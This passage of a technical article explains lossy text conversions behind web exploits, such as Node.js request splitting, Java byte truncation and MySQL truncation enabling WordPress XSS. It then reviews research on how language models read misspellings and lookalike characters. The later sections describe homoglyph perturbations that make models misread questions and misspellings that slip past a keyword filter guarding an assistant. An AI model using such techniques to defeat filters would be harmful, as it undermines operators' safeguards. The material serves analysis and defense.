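preimages. They are also easy to find, since adding 256 to a character's number always gives another one. PortSwigger's *Bypassing character blocklists with unicode overflows*, a 2025 article from a company that makes tools for testing websites, gives U+4E41, U+4F41, U+5041 and U+5141 as four characters that all become A. All four are Chinese characters, so nobody looking for lookalikes of A would think of them.

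PortSwigger reported that bug bounty hunters, who are paid for reporting flaws, were already using such characters to get past lists of forbidden ones. It added the technique to an extension for its scanner, so testers don't need to know the arithmetic. The article also describes a larger version of the same mistake in JavaScript, where the `fromCharCode` function keeps only the lowest 16 bits of a number. Adding 65,536 to the code for the digit 1 therefore still produces a 1.

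*Lost in Translation* (Barnett, 2026) describes another case of lost bits, in which decoders for web addresses treat the bytes of a UTF-8 character separately and drop the highest bit of each. The Greek capital alpha, which is CE 91 in UTF-8, would become 4E 11, the letter N followed by a control code. Zanni found that SQL Server's `CHAR` function instead returns NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, for any number above 255. Joining text to NULL gives NULL, so a file path built with the result also becomes NULL.

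### Two requests from one in Node.js

The best-documented case of byte truncation is CVE-2018-12116, a flaw in Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. It involves HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange web pages. An HTTP request consists of lines of text, each ending in the control characters carriage return (0D) and line feed (0A), and a blank line marks the end of the headers. If an attacker can insert line breaks into a request that a server sends, the receiving computer may read it as two requests, which is called request splitting.

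Node.js had a defence. If a program asked for a path that contained line breaks, Node.js replaced them with the harmless escapes %0D and %0A. In versions 8 and earlier, it then converted a request without a body to Latin-1 by keeping the lowest byte of each 16-bit unit. For an attacker who supplied U+010D (č) and U+010A (Ċ), the steps were:

| Stage | Carriage return | Line feed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies | č, U+010D | Ċ, U+010A |
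| After escaping | č, unchanged | Ċ, unchanged |
| After conversion to Latin-1 | byte 0D | byte 0A |

This was the second such flaw in Node.js. In January 2016, Klein's *HTTP Response Splitting in Node.js* had reported the same sequence in response headers, where Node.js deleted line breaks from the text and then created new ones by truncation. The project fixed that flaw, CVE-2016-2216, within three weeks, but request paths remained vulnerable.

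A Mozilla engineer learned of the request version from a bug report. According to *Security Bugs in Practice*, the engineer's account, someone had used Node.js to request the path `/café🐶`, and the server had received `/café=6`. UTF-16 stores the dog as two units, D83D and DC36, whose last bytes, 3D and 36, are the codes for an equals sign and the digit 6. The é survived because its code point, U+00E9, fits in one byte.

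The engineer then searched the servers behind Firefox Accounts for requests that had no body and a path containing a user's text. There were three:

- A request that delivered notifications carried no special privileges, so an attacker would have gained nothing from splitting it.
- A request that fetched keys for checking certificates was exploitable in the development system. In the production system, a proxy with strict rules blocked unexpected requests.
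- A request that deleted an email address from an account went to an internal data service, and here the flaw was exploitable.

Most operations in the data service took email addresses as hexadecimal digits, but deletion took them as plain text. In a test system, the engineer registered a strange but valid address and then deleted it. The deletion request split in two, and the second part was a request the engineer had hidden in the address.

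The server changed the address to lowercase before Node.js truncated it, so the engineer chose characters that would produce the right bytes after both conversions. To get the letter T in "HTTP", for example, the engineer used Ɔ (U+0186). Its own last byte is useless, but its lowercase form, ɔ (U+0254), ends in byte 54, which is T. A check therefore has to account for the whole chain of conversions, because a character that looks harmless under each one separately can be dangerous when they are combined.

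The injected request was harmless, but the engineer thought other requests could have reset a password or created an account for an email address the attacker did not control. Mozilla found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. It deployed a fix in just under 24 hours, partly because an intern had already changed the deletion request, for consistency, to use hexadecimal digits, which truncation cannot alter because they are all ASCII.

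Node.js's security team first told Mozilla that it could not change the behaviour in existing versions for compatibility reasons, but that version 10 would fix it. After a report by Arkadiy Tetelman, however, the project copied the fix from version 10 into versions 6 and 8, as Vagg (2018) announced in *Security updates for all active release lines, November 2018*. The notice rates the flaw as medium severity.

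The corrected versions stop with an error if a request path contains a character above U+00FF. Misch found the same limit too broad for PostgreSQL's command lines, but it is exact here because each Latin-1 byte has the same number as its code point, so truncation changes every character above U+00FF and no others.

### The same truncation in Java

Java also stores text in 16-bit units, and a short instruction can turn a unit into a byte by silently discarding the upper half. Bai and Chen (2026) found this instruction in many widely used libraries. Their Black Hat Asia talk, *Cast Attack*, calls the discarded half "ghost bits". In one of their examples, a file named `1.陪sp` is uploaded to the web server Tomcat. A WAF lets the file through, but Tomcat keeps only the last byte of 陪 (U+966A), which is the letter j, and saves the file as `1.jsp`, which the server can run as a program.

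Positive Technologies' *Cast Attack* (2026), a summary of the talk, reports that the researchers' automatic analysis of source code found more than 8,000 places where truncation can occur. Most of them may be harmless. An attacker needs one that handles text from outside after a check has approved it.

Code in several products met those conditions. The resulting flaws include CVE-2025-41242 in the Spring framework, which could let an attacker read files, and CVE-2026-21933 in Java's own small web server. CVE-2025-7962 in Angus Mail, a library for sending email, has the widest reach because many other products contain the library.

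Bai and Chen demonstrated the consequences on Confluence, a program for sharing documents within a company. An administrator had restricted registration to addresses at the company's domain. The researchers entered an address that ended in that domain but contained characters that Angus Mail truncated to line breaks. Confluence checked the end of the address and accepted it. The mail server treated the first line break as the end of the recipient's address and sent the confirmation message to the researchers' mailbox, which let them complete the registration.

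Refusing characters above U+00FF would have stopped this attack, but not every attack in the talk. Jetty, another Java web server, converted hexadecimal digits with a formula that did not check whether its input was a digit and gave > the same value as E. An attacker could therefore write %2E, the escape for a full stop, as %2>, which contains only ASCII characters and which a filter would dismiss as invalid.

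Barnett gives one reason such flaws can persist after someone reports them. When a researcher finds a way past a company's WAF, the supplier often adds a rule that blocks the reported input. Reports of that input then stop, and the company may postpone repairing the application. The new rule tests the text as the WAF decodes it, so it fails if the application decodes the next variant differently.

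### Text that MySQL cut short

A conversion can also be dangerous when it deletes characters instead of replacing them. MySQL's original `utf8` character set stores at most three bytes per character, but UTF-8 needs four for emoji and some other symbols. Outside strict mode, MySQL discarded a four-byte character and everything after it. *WordPress up to version 4.1.2 Stored XSS vulnerability* (2015), an account by the researcher who found the flaw, gives an example in which `ex𝌆tic` became `ex`. MySQL produced a warning, but applications had to request it.

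WordPress, a program for running websites, lets visitors use a few HTML tags in comments and checks that each comment is well formed. The researcher submitted this one:

`<abbr title='Web𝌆log'>blog!</abbr>`

The tag is complete and permitted, so WordPress accepted the comment. MySQL stored only the beginning:

`<abbr title='Web`

The title now has an opening quote but no closing one, so a browser treats everything up to the next single quote on the page as part of the title. The researcher put that quote in the author name of a second comment, followed by an instruction to run a script. The name was harmless text on its own, but after the broken comment, the browser read the instruction as part of the tag and ran the script when a visitor moved the mouse over the element.

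This version worked only if the website's design placed no other single quote between the two comments. The researcher found another version that needed only one comment and did not depend on the design. By default, an administrator had to approve a visitor's first comment, but later comments from the same visitor appeared automatically. If an administrator then opened the page, the script could create a new administrator account for the attacker.

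MySQL stored only characters that WordPress had approved, in the same order. The conversion removed the closing quote, so a check on individual characters could not have found the problem. Here the set D consists of strings with an unfinished tag, and there is no fixed limit on the number of their preimages. After `Web`, the attacker can choose any of the 1,048,576 code points that need four bytes, then add any text that makes the whole comment acceptable.

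OpenCVE's *CVE-2015-3438* (2015) lists all WordPress versions before 4.1.2 as affected when MySQL runs without strict mode. The researcher thought an attack on 4.1.1 was unlikely to succeed because WordPress had been adding parts of the fix since October 2014. The complete fix appeared in April 2015, almost 14 months after the flaw was reported. WordPress's developers tried enabling strict mode but reversed the change because it broke too many third-party plug-ins.

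In strict mode, MySQL rejects the text. The Japanese security company MBSD (2016) inserted a string with a cherry emoji into a `utf8` column on MySQL 5.6 and received the error "Incorrect string value" instead of a shortened string. An administrator can turn strict mode off, however, and aldeid's *Overflow mysql varchar* shows a single command that does so. MBSD also notes that the truncation drew attention through a flaw in Joomla, another program for running websites (CVE-2015-8562).

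Switching to `utf8mb4`, the MySQL character set that stores four-byte characters, removes the most convenient way to trigger the truncation, and WordPress made it the default. But the researcher found that MySQL also truncated text at invalid byte sequences, which `utf8mb4` does not prevent.

### Telling the conversions apart

A tester who sees only a website's output may not know which conversion changed a character. Evans (2009) wrote that tests could not distinguish best-fit mapping from a deliberate attempt to merge lookalike characters, and therefore put both in one category. The difference matters to developers because each requires a fix in a different place.

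A tester can send Ł to help identify the conversion. An L in the reply suggests best-fit mapping, an A suggests byte truncation, and a question mark suggests a default character. NFKC leaves Ł unchanged. An emoji followed by ordinary text will reveal the MySQL behaviour, because the text after the emoji disappears.

The table below compares how many inputs each conversion turns into the same output. The figures for best-fit mapping and the default character are for single characters, and the default character figure assumes code page 1252.

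| Conversion | Rule | Size of the preimage set | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fit mapping in Windows | a fixed table for each code page | up to 22 for the less-than sign | no error, but a flag on one function writes the default character instead |
| Best-fit mapping in SQL Server | the same kind of table | up to 22 for the less-than sign | none |
| Default character in SQL Server | a question mark for any character without a record | about 62,800 for the question mark | none |
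| Byte truncation of 16-bit units (older Node.js, Java) | keep the lowest 8 bits | 256 units for each byte | an error for request paths in corrected versions of Node.js, none for the Java instruction |
| Byte truncation of whole code points | remainder after division by 256 | 4,352 code points for each byte | depends on the program |
| String truncation in MySQL | cut the text at the first character the column cannot store | no fixed limit | yes, an error instead of shortened text |

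## How language models recover the intended text from lookalikes and misspellings

A language model can often answer a question about "a youneg s5wan" as if the question had said "a young swan", even though the model has no conversion table like the ones Windows uses for best-fit mapping. It must have learned to do this during training, and researchers have to run experiments to find out how.

### What reaches the model

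Before a model processes a text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, describe its two stages:

1. To build the vocabulary, the software splits a large collection of text into bytes and finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often. It adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new piece, then repeats the process.
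2. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

A common word usually ends up as one token, while an unusual spelling stays in several pieces. Llama 3.1, a model from the company Meta, uses this method. For four forms of the word "young", its tokenizer starts from these bytes:

| Form | Text | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | young | 79 6F 75 6E 67 |
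| Misspelled | youneg | 79 6F 75 6E 65 67 |
| Fullwidth | ｙｏｕｎｇ | EF BD 99 EF BD 8F EF BD 95 EF BD 8E EF BD 87 |
| Mixed script, with Cyrillic о | yоung | 79 D0 BE 75 6E 67 |

The first two forms come from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025). The plain word is a single token, but "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg". The fullwidth form shares no bytes with the plain word, so none of the merges that build "young" can apply to it. In the mixed-script form, the tokenizer could still join the last three letters, but the Cyrillic о prevents it from forming "you" or "young".

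The model then looks up the list of numbers it learned for each token during training. The list for "you" has no built-in connection with the list for "young", although the words share three letters.

The tokenizer does not repair the text, but joining its tokens gives back the original bytes, including those of the Cyrillic о. The model therefore receives the disguised word intact, whereas a program that reads the text after a best-fit conversion receives only the substitute characters.

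Applying NFKC normalization before tokenization would convert the fullwidth form to ordinary characters but leave the Cyrillic о unchanged, because Unicode does not treat it as a variant of the Latin o. Researchers call such lookalikes homoglyphs (*Data interference*, 2025).

### Scrambled words in 2023

In an early test of this ability, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (*Unnatural Error Correction*, 2023) gave models sentences with the letters scrambled within words. One began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", meaning "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". The sentences came from news quizzes published between March and August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them.

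In one task, the models had to restore 418 sentences. The researchers measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate two texts, and calculated how much of it each model removed:

recovery rate = (distance before − distance after) ÷ distance before.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reduced the edit distance between the scrambled text and the original by about 95%, even when all the letters in each word were scrambled. The other models did nearly as well when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but much worse otherwise.

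In another task, the models answered 346 questions about scrambled passages. A model can sometimes guess an answer without understanding the passage, so Cao and colleagues also tested passages in which random letters replaced the real ones. GPT-4 scored 87.8% with every word scrambled, on a scale where 0% is the accuracy on the random-letter passages and 100% is the accuracy on the unscrambled ones.

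A similar gap between models appeared on mathematical word problems. When the researchers completely scrambled the questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

Scrambling a word keeps all its letters, so in one respect it is easier to undo than a misspelling that drops a letter or a lookalike that replaces one. Cao and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4 and did not know why it did so well. They suggested that its training might have included text with many errors or exercises in repairing damaged text, or that the ability might appear as models get larger. Some older evidence supports the training explanation. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that a 2018 study found neural models were less accurate on noisy text, but that training on such text reduced the drop in accuracy.

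### Correctly spelled words in unfamiliar pieces

A misspelling changes both the letters of a word and the way the tokenizer cuts it. To study the second effect alone, Zheng and colleagues kept the spelling correct and changed only the tokens. A word of n bytes has n − 1 places where it can be cut, so it can have up to

2ⁿ⁻¹

divisions, or 16 for "young". A tokenizer always chooses the same one. The researchers bypassed it and gave the models random divisions, or one token per character, which an ordinary user cannot do by typing.

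They tested three models on 20 benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns.

| Model | Size | Random division | One token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 73.1% | 62.0% |

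Some losses were much larger than the average. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Qwen lost 3.6 percentage points with one token per character and OLMo lost 49. The two models are the same size, so size alone does not explain the difference.

Within a family of models, larger models do seem more robust. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on three sizes of Qwen 2.5. On ARC-Easy, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 24.5 points, the 3-billion model lost 6.7 and the 7-billion model lost 2.3.

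Unusual tokens can even help a model with tasks that depend on spelling. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to count how often a letter occurred in a word, and its accuracy rose from 66.5% with the usual tokens to 73.5% with one token per character. A likely reason is that a whole-word token doesn't show the word's spelling, so the model has to remember it from training.

### Real typing errors

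Tsuji and colleagues tested how Google's Gemma 2 and other models handle misspellings by asking for the word that matches a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only definitions that a model could answer when they were spelled correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word. With this one error, the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters still answered 86% correctly, the 9-billion model 93% and the 27-billion model 95%.

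This test is harder than ordinary careless typing because it targets the most important word. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) used more realistic errors, based on the keyboard layouts of several languages. It tested 18 open models and found noticeable losses in both large and small ones. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not help. These findings are compatible with the Gemma results, where losses were smaller in the larger models but did not disappear.

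### How the pieces become a word

A model processes tokens in a series of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a feedforward network processes each token's state separately.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for whole words in the hidden states of Llama 2, an older Meta model with 32 layers. (This is Guy Kaplan of the Hebrew University, not the Microsoft specialist.) They split words that are normally one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the last piece's hidden state with the stored list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and checked whether the closest match was the original word.

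This was true of more than 80% of the words at the best layer, near the middle of the model. When the researchers introduced typing errors instead, the figure was only about 40%, although 66% of the misspelled words matched in at least one layer. The model represents many misspelled words as the correct ones, but it does so much less reliably than it recognizes correctly spelled words split into unusual pieces.

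Words that normally need several tokens have no stored list to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the hidden state of each word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model repeated 64% of the words correctly at the best layer, but failed at every layer for 22.6%.

Finding a word in a hidden state does not prove that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers deleted the feedforward updates that pointed to the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could find fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had little or no effect.

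Kaplan and colleagues also asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split, and it answered 88% correctly. Accuracy fell to 74% when they deleted random updates, and to 41% when they deleted the updates that pointed to the country's name. General damage could therefore explain 14 of the 47 points lost, while the other 33 seem to depend on the rebuilt name. This is good evidence that the model uses the word it rebuilds, but the names were spelled correctly. For typing errors, they only observed the hidden states, and they did not test lookalikes.

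Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the role of attention from that of the feedforward network. They copied parts of the model's internal state from divided words that it rebuilds well to others that it rebuilds badly, and measured how far each copied part moved the badly rebuilt word's state towards that of the well-rebuilt one.

| Pair | Rebuilt well | Rebuilt badly | Distance closed by copying attention | Distance closed by copying the feedforward output |
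|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different first piece | po + or | err + or | 53% | up to 28% |
| Same first piece | fo + lder | fo + od | 1% | 53% |

The percentages are averages over more than 6,000 pairs of each kind in Llama 2. They suggest that attention carries information about the first piece to the last one, where the feedforward network combines it with the last piece. Most of this happens in Llama 2's second layer. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in 12 models from eight families, though in some models they took up to ten layers.

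Researchers disagree on whether the feedforward network contains something like a dictionary. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving words from an inner lexicon, which they call "soft" because several vectors can combine to represent one word. If retrieval were all or nothing, gradually weakening the network's output should make a word disappear suddenly at some point. Busigin and Pinter found a smooth decline instead, which counts against a strict lookup, so the network bears little resemblance to a WCTABLE.

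Recovery can fail even when every letter is right. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted sensible continuations, such as "technology". When the word was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Both teams relied largely on older models, and Busigin and Pinter tested only English words that have a token of their own, so the findings may not apply to rare words and names, which tokenizers normally split.

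Yang and colleagues examined the most extreme division, one token per character, in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They counted how many of the original tokens they could find in the hidden states:

recovery score = original tokens found ÷ original tokens in the text.

The best layer's score ranged from 51% to 97%, depending on the model and the test. Removing the recovered word from the hidden states of its characters reduced the models' accuracy, and so did blocking attention between the characters of a word. Both interventions reduced accuracy much more in the early layers than in the late ones, so the models seem to rebuild the words early and use them soon afterwards.

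The recovery score nevertheless does not reliably predict which model will lose the least accuracy. On ARC-Easy, Llama 3.2 recovered 69.9% of the tokens and lost 35.8 points of accuracy, while the larger Qwen 2.5 recovered only 53.8% and lost 2.3 points. Yang and colleagues found that early recovery was associated with smaller losses within a model family, but they could not explain the differences between families.

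### Neurons that respond to typing errors

Tsuji and colleagues looked for smaller parts of the model that deal with misspellings. A neuron, in this context, is a single value inside a feedforward network. For each one, they measured its average activity on three versions of the same definitions: correctly spelled, misspelled, and correctly spelled but divided into as many tokens as the misspelled version. They then calculated

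typo score = activity(misspelled) − max[activity(correct), activity(divided)].

A high score means the neuron responds to the wrong letters and not just to the extra tokens. The researchers called the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons", switched them off and repeated the test. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Gemma 2 model | Neurons switched off | Accuracy, correct spelling | Accuracy, one typing error |
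|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | none | 100% | 86% |
| 2 billion parameters | random | 98% | 87% |
| 2 billion parameters | typo neurons | 84% | 73% |
| 27 billion parameters | none | 100% | 95% |
| 27 billion parameters | random | 98% | 94% |
| 27 billion parameters | typo neurons | 96% | 91% |

The typo neurons matter more than random ones, especially in the small model. But switching them off lowered that model's score by 16 points on correct text and only 13 on misspelled text. If they mainly repaired misspellings, the loss on correct text should have been small. They probably do general processing of words and grammar that misspelled text needs more of.

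The results for attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, are weaker. In the largest Gemma model, switching off the heads that responded most to errors reduced accuracy on correct text to 69%, but switching off random heads reduced it to 35%. The chosen heads were therefore less important than average.

Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish components that repair an error from those disturbed by it, since both behave differently when the error is present. They also ran each experiment only once. Their results make a separate spelling corrector inside these models unlikely, but do not show which components correct errors.

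### Lookalikes that people can read and models miss

In May 2026, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues tried to write homework questions that students could read but AI models would answer wrongly (*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*). They first replaced characters in well-known textbook questions with lookalikes, but this mostly failed. ChatGPT and Gemini solved one question even after the researchers had altered nearly every character, making it hard for people to read.

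The researchers suspected that the models had memorised the questions. One question was whether the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is always irrational, which is true. The researchers deleted the first "rational", which made the statement false, since √2 × √2 = 2. The models restored the missing word and proved the familiar theorem.

Alexander and colleagues then exploited this tendency. They changed a number so that the question differed from the textbook version, and wrote the new number with a lookalike that a model had failed to identify when asked about it directly.

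| Question as a person would read it | Question the model answered |
|---|---|
| A jug holds 6 gallons | A jug holds 8 gallons, as in the textbook |
| The product of 7x and y | The product of x and y |
| 7/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … |
| 7/2 + 7/4 + 7/8 + … | π/2 + π/4 + π/8 + … |

The last two rows show that a model's interpretation depends on the surrounding text. ChatGPT read a single lookalike of 7 as the 1 of the standard series, but when all the numbers were lookalikes of 7, that series no longer fitted and it chose π. Its method for that sum was still right, because a factor common to all the terms does not affect it.

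A formula from probability theory helps to explain the jug example. Let s be the character on the page. The odds that it stands for 6 and not 8 are

P(6 | s) ÷ P(8 | s) = [P(s | 6) ÷ P(s | 8)] × [P(6) ÷ P(8)].

The last fraction describes what the reader expects before seeing the character. Suppose the puzzle has an 8-gallon jug 100 times as often as a 6-gallon one, so this fraction is 1/100. If the reader recognises a 6, the first fraction might be 10,000, which makes the odds 100 to 1 in favour of 6. If the character is unfamiliar, it favours neither number, so the first fraction is 1 and the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of 8. The models' answers follow this pattern, even if they don't calculate the formula.

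The researchers tested 69 questions and found a version of each that led to a wrong answer. They needed 1.54 attempts on average for ChatGPT and 1.67 for Gemini, and changed about three characters per attempt. Because they selected lookalikes that the models did not recognise and tried again after each failure, these averages measure how easily a determined person can find a gap, not how often a model misses a randomly chosen lookalike. The researchers also judged for themselves which characters people can read.

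### Understanding, noticing and copying

A model can recover the intended word from altered text without detecting the alteration. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 correctly spelled words split into unusual tokens and asked it to repeat each word, correcting any errors. It succeeded 92.0% of the time. They then paired such a word with a real misspelling in normal tokens and asked the model which was misspelled. It chose correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

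The model could therefore identify the word but could hardly tell whether it was spelled correctly. The version of Llama 3.1 not yet trained to follow instructions had similar scores, 90.8% and 48.2%. But such versions write very differently from instruction-trained ones. When one received a recipe request as one token per character, it began its reply with "I aam glade tio hear", as if imitating a bad speller.

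Instruction training, in which a model learns from pairs of requests and replies, largely removes this imitation. Zheng and colleagues found that it does so only if markers separate the request from the reply. Without the markers, the share of output words on a list of common English words fell from 79% to 7%. A fluent reply therefore doesn't show that the model took the request to be correctly spelled.

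A model can also report a problem without recovering the intended text. When ChatGPT replaced the lookalike of 7 with a 1, it wrote that some symbols did not seem to have displayed correctly, then solved the textbook series anyway.

Models also have trouble with spelling errors in pictures. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude on errors from real Chinese and English images. The models did much worse than people, particularly at correcting the errors. Producing errors on request can also be difficult for models. In an example from *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a model was told to misspell six adjectives in a passage and changed only some of them.

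Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a further ability, copying text exactly, in *When Copying Is Hard*. They asked three small models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and program code, as well as random keys. The models sometimes replaced a token with a plausible but wrong one, and sometimes continued past the end of the passage. Most errors occurred where the model gave the right token and its closest alternative almost equal scores. Software that adjusted these close decisions increased the number of exact copies by about 35% without retraining the models.

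Models also miscopy text that has no spelling to correct, so a plausible replacement may not be a spelling correction. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copy long strings of only two symbols, such as 0 and 1. All three made errors, and they often copied fewer than half of the longer strings correctly. They did worse on more repetitive strings. Wen and colleagues think a model finds its place by matching similar stretches of text, so repetition can lead it to the wrong stretch.

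One error can lead to more, because a model bases each new token partly on its earlier output. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) adds that instruction training may encourage models to shorten or reorganise long, repetitive data. A wrong copy is therefore weak evidence that the model silently corrected the text, unless the change turns an unusual spelling into a standard one.

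### Transcriptions that correct the original

Such changes do occur when models transcribe pictures of text. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies one character at a time. Vision-language models (VLMs), which combine an image processor with a language model, are replacing it in many applications. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) compared 15 systems on altered text and found that VLMs often wrote the expected word instead of the one on the page.

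The study measured how much the alterations raised the share of wrongly transcribed words:

| Type of system | Increase in word errors |
|---|---|
| General-purpose vision-language models | up to 6.9 percentage points on English text |
| Vision-language models specialised in OCR | 0.1 to 3.4 points |
| Traditional OCR | less than 0.8 points |

Changing 5% of the characters also raised errors in the rest of the text by a factor of up to 7.3, so a proofreader who checked only the misspelled words would miss some of the errors.

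The corrections can also be inconsistent. In a test on historical documents from Uruguay, *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that the model Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but left the misspelling "permamentes" unchanged. A historian studying how people spelled would get a misleading mixture of original and corrected spellings.

The CER in the study's title stands for character error rate, the usual measure of a transcription's quality. Changing "avejas" to "abejas" alters one letter, which adds only 0.05 percentage points to the error rate of a 2,000-character page. A transcription can therefore get an excellent score even if it has lost the spellings that made the document interesting.

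Traditional OCR is not always more faithful. In the same test, the traditional system DocTR did not seem to correct spelling, but it misread some characters. Surya, a vision-language model, kept more of the original spellings than the other models of its kind, but it often chose an English word over a Spanish one when the writing was unclear.

Models can make unnecessary changes when asked to correct a text. *CLFEC* (2026) tested proofreading of professional Chinese texts, some of which contained no errors. One set-up of the model DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.154 edits per 100 characters in the error-free texts. Running the model as an agent, which works through a task in several steps, lowered the rate to 0.391.

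Unlike a proofreader's client, who expects changes and can compare the two versions, someone who requests a transcription expects no changes and may keep only the result. If the model writes "abejas", the reader can't tell whether the page had "abejas" or "avejas" without checking the original image.

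## Filtering text before a language model, and where the comparison with Windows holds

Suppose a company runs a customer assistant on a language model and wants it to reveal nothing about an unreleased product called Saturn. The company puts a filter in front of the model to block any message containing that name. A customer asks, "When does the Satrun come out?" The filter finds no match and lets the message through. The model will probably answer as if the customer had written Saturn, since most models recover the intended word from a simple misspelling.

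The soft hyphen got past PHP-CGI's check in much the same way. Both checks were correct about the text they tested, because "Satrun" is not "Saturn" and a soft hyphen is not a hyphen. In each case, the consumer then acted on a different form of the text, which the check had not tested. The cases are alike only in this respect, but it explains why a longer list of forbidden words would be a poor repair for the assistant. The two consumers arrive at the other form in different ways, and this affects which repairs work for both.

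### A fixed table and a learned reading

On a given code page, best-fit mapping turns a character into the same byte or bytes whatever text surrounds it, so a developer can check the table for dangerous results. In a discussion of the web's encoding standard, Sivonen (2019) examined Windows' default mappings on three East Asian code pages. Some unusual characters had entries, but Sivonen could rule out a security risk from those on the Japanese and Korean pages because they never produced an ASCII byte.

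How a language model reads a character or word depends on context. ChatGPT read the same lookalike of 7 as 1 in one series and as π in another. It might read "Satrun" as a product name in a question about release dates and as a surname in a guest list.

A developer can list the few characters that best-fit mapping turns into a less-than sign, but the set of messages that a language model understands as questions about Saturn has no clear boundary. Replacing one letter of "saturn" with another lowercase letter gives 6 × 25 = 150 spellings, and replacing two gives 15 × 25² = 9,375. A model would recognise only some of these, and there is no rule for predicting which. A customer could also leave the name out and ask about "the ringed-planet product". The set may also change whenever the company switches to a new model, whereas Microsoft has frozen its best-fit tables.

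Unlike a program that reads text after a best-fit conversion, a language model normally receives the original characters and can comment on them. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) asked Llama 3.1 for the capital of "Crance". It replied, "I think you meant 'France,'" and named Paris. A model trained to refuse certain requests can also refuse misspelled versions of them, which provides a second check that a Windows program's start-up code lacks.

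The exception is a model whose tokenizer normalizes the text before splitting it. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenizers, lists NFKC among the normalizations a tokenizer can apply. NFKC turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so the model receives the same input whichever one the user typed. This conversion is silent in the same sense as on Windows, and a filter in front of such a model can apply the same normalization before it checks the text.

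On Windows, a developer who knows the code page can calculate the converted string f(x) and test it. A language model receives the original text, and its reading of that text exists only in its hidden states until it writes something, so the developer has no converted string to test before then.

Programmers can switch best-fit mapping off with `WC_NO_BEST_FIT_CHARS`, though some characters then become question marks. Language models have no such flag, and few users would want one, because a model that took every typing or grammatical error literally would be much less useful. David and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 40% of real messages to language models contain such errors.

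### The safety condition with probabilities

A Windows conversion f is safe for an input x only if the converted string f(x) is not in D, the set of dangerous strings. A language model can read the same x in more than one way, so the condition needs a probability for each possible reading.

Let c be the context, which includes the developer's instructions and the rest of the conversation. Let P(y | x, c) be the probability that the model treats the input x as if it were the plain text y. The probability of a dangerous reading is

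r(x, c) = Σ P(y | x, c), summed over every y in D.

Best-fit mapping is a special case in which one string, f(x), has all the probability. Then r is 1 if f(x) is dangerous and 0 if it is not, and the old condition means that r = 0. A language model will rarely give exactly 0, so the developer has to choose a small limit, ε, and require that

r(x, c) ≤ ε.

Suppose the model reads "Satrun" in the customer's question as Saturn with probability 0.95, as a surname with probability 0.03 and as an unknown word with probability 0.02. If D contains only questions about Saturn, r is 0.95. In a guest list, r might be 0.01. A filter that ignores context has to treat both messages alike, so it either misses the question or wrongly refuses the guest list.

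A filter can only estimate r. Call the estimate r̂ and suppose the filter accepts a message when r̂ ≤ t. If the estimate were never too low by more than δ, every accepted message would satisfy

r(x, c) ≤ t + δ.

This would be a useful guarantee, but nobody knows how to establish δ for every possible message. A filter's error rate on a test sample is a reasonable guide to how often it will be wrong on similar messages. But an attacker looks for a message on which the filter's estimate is far too low, and the error rate is little guide to how the filter will handle that message.

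Repeated attempts matter too. If each attempt has probability r of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

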